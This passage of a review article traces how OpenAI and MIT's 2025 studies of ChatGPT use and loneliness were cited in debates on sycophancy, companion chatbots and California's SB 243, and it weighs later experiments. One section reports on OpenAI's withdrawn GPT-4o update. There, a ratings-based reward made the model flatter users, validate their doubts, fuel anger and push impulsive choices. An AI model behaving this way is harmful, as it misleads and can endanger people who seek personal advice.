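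The trial's results give less cause for suspicion because they ran against OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI put its name to a finding that linked heavier use of its main product to more loneliness, dependence and problematic use. The revision kept that link but removed the apparent advantage of voice, a feature OpenAI was promoting.

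## How the studies were used in later debate on reliance, sycophancy and companion chatbots

Five weeks after the two papers came out, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April 2025, three days after completing the release.

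### Flattery and the withdrawn update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of the failure. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers over good ones. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it.

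The company also admitted that it had research under way on "mirroring and emotional reliance" that was not yet part of its release process. It did not name the March papers, but they are an obvious example. OpenAI had published tools for detecting emotional dependence in March, then released a new model in April without such a check. The tools might not have caught the problem anyway, because they detect signs of attachment, such as pet names, and a model can praise someone's plan to stop taking medication without showing any.

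A 2025 thread on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, lists both papers as supporting links beneath the company's announcement. They are reasonable background because both name sycophancy as a concern, but neither measured its effects. The trial's closest test compared an engaging voice with a neutral one. The instructions for these voices changed the model's tone, but nobody recorded whether it agreed with users too much.

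OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". Six weeks earlier, it had called emotional engagement rare. Both statements can be true because the classifiers can miss personal questions asked in neutral language. A model that agrees with everything could still greatly harm someone who calmly asks whether to leave a marriage.

### Companion products and California's law

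By late May, AI Frontiers had applied the findings to companion products, suggesting that Mark Zuckerberg's plan to relieve loneliness with AI friends "could backfire". It also cautioned that a purpose-built companion might affect people differently, since OpenAI had not tuned ChatGPT for emotional support, and that the trial had excluded anyone under 18. Later uses of the research often left out both cautions.

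Both cautions apply to the debate over California's Senate Bill 243, a companion chatbot bill that was largely a response to harm to teenagers. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), prepared for a hearing on 8 April, drew on an older OpenAI document, the 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, in raising the concern that people might form relationships with a model and need less human contact.

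An altered account of the trial seems to have entered the debate by July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) mentions a "survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users" in which only a small subset used the chatbot as a companion, but those who did reported more loneliness and less social interaction. The source was probably *Supportive?*, an article reposted by the MIT Media Lab, or one very like it. *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 companion users, with the same 12% and 14% figures that the Committee gives, and then the trial. It correctly calls the trial randomised and attributes the loneliness to heavy use.

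The Committee's sentence calls the trial a survey, which matters little because the link between use and loneliness was only a correlation anyway. Replacing heavy users with companion users is more serious. Fang and colleagues counted all time spent using the chatbot, including time spent working on a budget. Legislators reading the sentence would think that researchers had found harm from companionship, which the bill proposed to regulate.

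StateScoop went further in its coverage of the bill, writing that the study "revealed that companion chatbots can be more addictive than social media", although the trial included neither a companion product nor social media.

The bill might cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, because its July text defined a companion chatbot as a system with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. But the trial offers little support for the bill's rules. One required a reminder every three hours that the chatbot is not human, whereas the trial's heaviest user averaged under half an hour a day. Another restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which the researchers did not test. The case for suicide protocols came from deaths and lawsuits and did not depend on the trial.

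In September 2025, Guingrich and Graziano published a study that assigned people to spend ten minutes a day either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. They cite the trial's lack of a comparison group as a reason for caution about its averages, and their own study included one. After 21 days, they found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 62% of the word-game group had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika group had kept chatting. This gives some reason to doubt the claim that companion chatbots are unusually addictive, though people assigned to use one may get less attached than people who seek one out.

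Replika users reported wanting company more than the word-game players did after one week and after two. In the first week, they averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale, against 1.46 for the players. The difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the earlier difference as a greater desire to connect with others. However, the questions were about whether people wanted someone to talk to, support or company "right now", so people who felt worse could have given the same answers.

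Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe that it had helped their relationships, but their scores on the separate social health questionnaire showed no such pattern. Users' own opinions of how a companion chatbot affects them may therefore be unreliable.

Only 155 people finished, about 78 in each group. A simple comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one. The experiment weakens confident claims of harm but does not show that Replika is harmless. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), eleven days after Fang and colleagues replaced their paper.

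### OpenAI's estimate of attached users

Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) provided the kind of estimate of user numbers that the platform study had lacked. It estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. That would be 600,000 of the 400 million weekly users in March 2025. The corresponding share of messages is 0.03%, one-fifth as large.

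OpenAI describes its new definition of emotional reliance as "building on our prior work", most likely meaning the March papers. The definition covers signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is much narrower than the affective cues in the platform study, so the 0.15% figure is not an update of the earlier rates. OpenAI also warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially.

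The company used this definition to train GPT-5. It estimated that unsatisfactory replies had fallen by about 80% in recent real conversations involving emotional reliance. It also reported that, on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations, the share of replies that met its standard rose from 50% to 97%. The 50% score was for the August version of GPT-5. When OpenAI described that model's launch, it had reported "meaningful improvements" over GPT-4o in avoiding unhealthy emotional reliance. The low score on a hard test doesn't contradict that claim, but it suggests that users could learn little from it.

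OpenAI wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and built the automated test, so a high score is unsurprising. The clinicians it recruited provided a somewhat more independent check. In conversations about emotional reliance, they found 42% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across all the sensitive topics, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

All these figures measure the chatbot's replies, not whether users became less attached or saw more of their friends. In the trial's revised version, different instructions to the chatbot produced no significant difference in emotional dependence over four weeks. But those instructions only made a voice livelier or more formal, and encouraging people to spend time with friends could have a different effect. OpenAI would need to follow users over time to find out. It promised to include emotional reliance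 in its standard safety tests for future models, which addresses the gap it had admitted in May.

In February 2026, QOSHE's *The Emotional Implications of the AI Risk Report 2026*, a repost of a Psychology Today column, credited the OpenAI and MIT analysis of nearly 40 million interactions with finding that 0.15% of users show "increasing emotional dependency". The March papers contain no such estimate. The figure comes from OpenAI's October post, which estimated how many people show signs of attachment in a given week and did not report an increase.

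Researchers have mostly been more careful. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, a later paper on AI companions, appears to cite the trial only for the link between heavier use and worse scores, which survived the revision. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, describes the trial in the revised title's words, as a study of "extended chatbot use". But the review also mentions short-term relief "depending on interaction style", which may come from the withdrawn result for voice. The original claims about voice and topics have lasted longer in the two institutions' own summaries than in these papers.

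### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbots?

Fang had told reporters that it was unclear whether loneliness drives chatbot use or the reverse. Folk and Dunn (2026) addressed that question in a much longer study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, which surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over a year.

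The result depended on the measure of loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in social chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn said it is intuitive that loneliness predicts chatbot use, and called the reverse "more surprising and important". The evidence for the reverse is weaker, because it appears only with the single-question measure.

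Repeated surveys can show which of two changes came first, but something else, such as a slow divorce, could still have caused both. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. They also asked about using chatbots for company, so their results don't directly explain the trial's link between loneliness and time spent on ChatGPT for any purpose.

Dunn also supervised an experiment that compared talking to a chatbot with talking to another person. Li (2025) first reported it in a thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, and a journal article followed in 2026. The researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another first-year student they didn't know, or writing one sentence in a journal. According to UBC News' *Texting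 with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Sam was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after chatting with it.

Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but the students showed far less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. According to *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026), the human pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and a third of the participants in that group exchanged contact details at the end. They may have felt less lonely because they had met a possible friend on campus, regardless of what the texts said.

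Most of these students were not very lonely to begin with, so Sam had little loneliness to reduce. Dunn has said that companions might be more useful to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) offers some support for this. It describes a study of severely lonely college students in China, in which those who talked to Replika became less lonely, with improvements after one, three and five months.

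By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a correlational study of people who already use companions. Users with small social networks who sought emotional support from a companion had lower well-being. This does not refute the Chinese result, because isolated people who choose a companion may be in more distress than those who don't. The finding is still closer to the claims California's legislators were making than anything in the ChatGPT trial.

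### Giving up ChatGPT

The most direct follow-up, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages.

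Zhao and colleagues cite both March papers, naming Lampe only in the reference list, and argue that an experiment like the trial can show only what happens to new users. This is a little unfair, because the trial wasn't limited to them. But it did give every participant a chatbot and an assignment, whereas Zhao and colleagues' experiment tested the effects of an existing habit.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that gave up AI for 14 days than in the one-day group, a small effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one from the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The 14-day group also reported seeing others in person more often and having more social support, but showed no significant change in mood, general well-being or time spent working.

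Few participants had been using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84%, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of their conversation topics. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT replaces small exchanges people would otherwise have with one another. Some participants described asking relatives for recipes or working through ideas with colleagues. However, only 7.7% of written responses explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of an AI, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives.

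If that explanation is right, much of the earlier debate focused on the wrong problem. OpenAI's classifiers would not flag a request for a recipe, and training a model to discourage attachment would not make users go back to calling a parent for one.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Length | Result for loneliness | What it adds to the 2025 trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika and word games | 21 days | No significant difference | A companion product and a group without a chatbot |
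| Folk and Dunn | The same people at four points in time | 12 months | Rose after chatbot use on one measure of two | A longer period and a test of which change came first |
| Li | A chatbot, a human peer and a journal | 14 days | Fell only with a human peer | A human alternative |
| Zhao and colleagues | 14 days without AI and one day without it | 14 days, with a follow-up two weeks later | Fell slightly more after 14 days without AI | Existing habits and a long break from AI |

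The experiments' results conflict less than their headlines suggest. A simple comparison would need almost 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. Guingrich and Graziano had fewer than 80. Zhao and colleagues achieved this with about 310 by questioning the same people repeatedly and adjusting for their starting scores. The experiments also tested different changes. Adding ten minutes of Replika to someone's day may have very little effect, even if removing an assistant they rely on for everything has more.

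The result has limitations. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks and again rated their own loneliness, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. Those in the 14-day group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 in the one-day group, and the researchers had admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. In the one-day group, 74% completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. If the less lonely members of the one-day group were the ones who dropped out, giving up AI would look more beneficial than it was. The researchers reweighted the data to account for dropouts and found similar effects.

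The researchers had registered a plan to compare scores at the start and end, but they departed from it by using all the surveys in between. The planned kind of analysis gave a similar estimate. Still, the main result has a p-value of 0.028, not far below the usual 0.05 threshold, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone builds policy on it.

The follow-up is harder to interpret. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. People in the 14-day group said they were using AI less than the others, but account data shared by some participants showed no significant difference in use between the groups. The 14-day group may have kept up new social habits. But only 442 of the original 625 participants took part in the follow-up, and dropout was again higher in the one-day group.

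If time spent with ChatGPT makes people lonely, the heaviest daily users should benefit most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this, although people who had held an account for longer did benefit more. Their participants estimated their own daily use, which makes the comparison less precise, and all of them used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, about three times the average in the 2025 trial. Even so, the result makes it less likely that the trial's link between daily minutes and loneliness arose simply because more use caused more loneliness.
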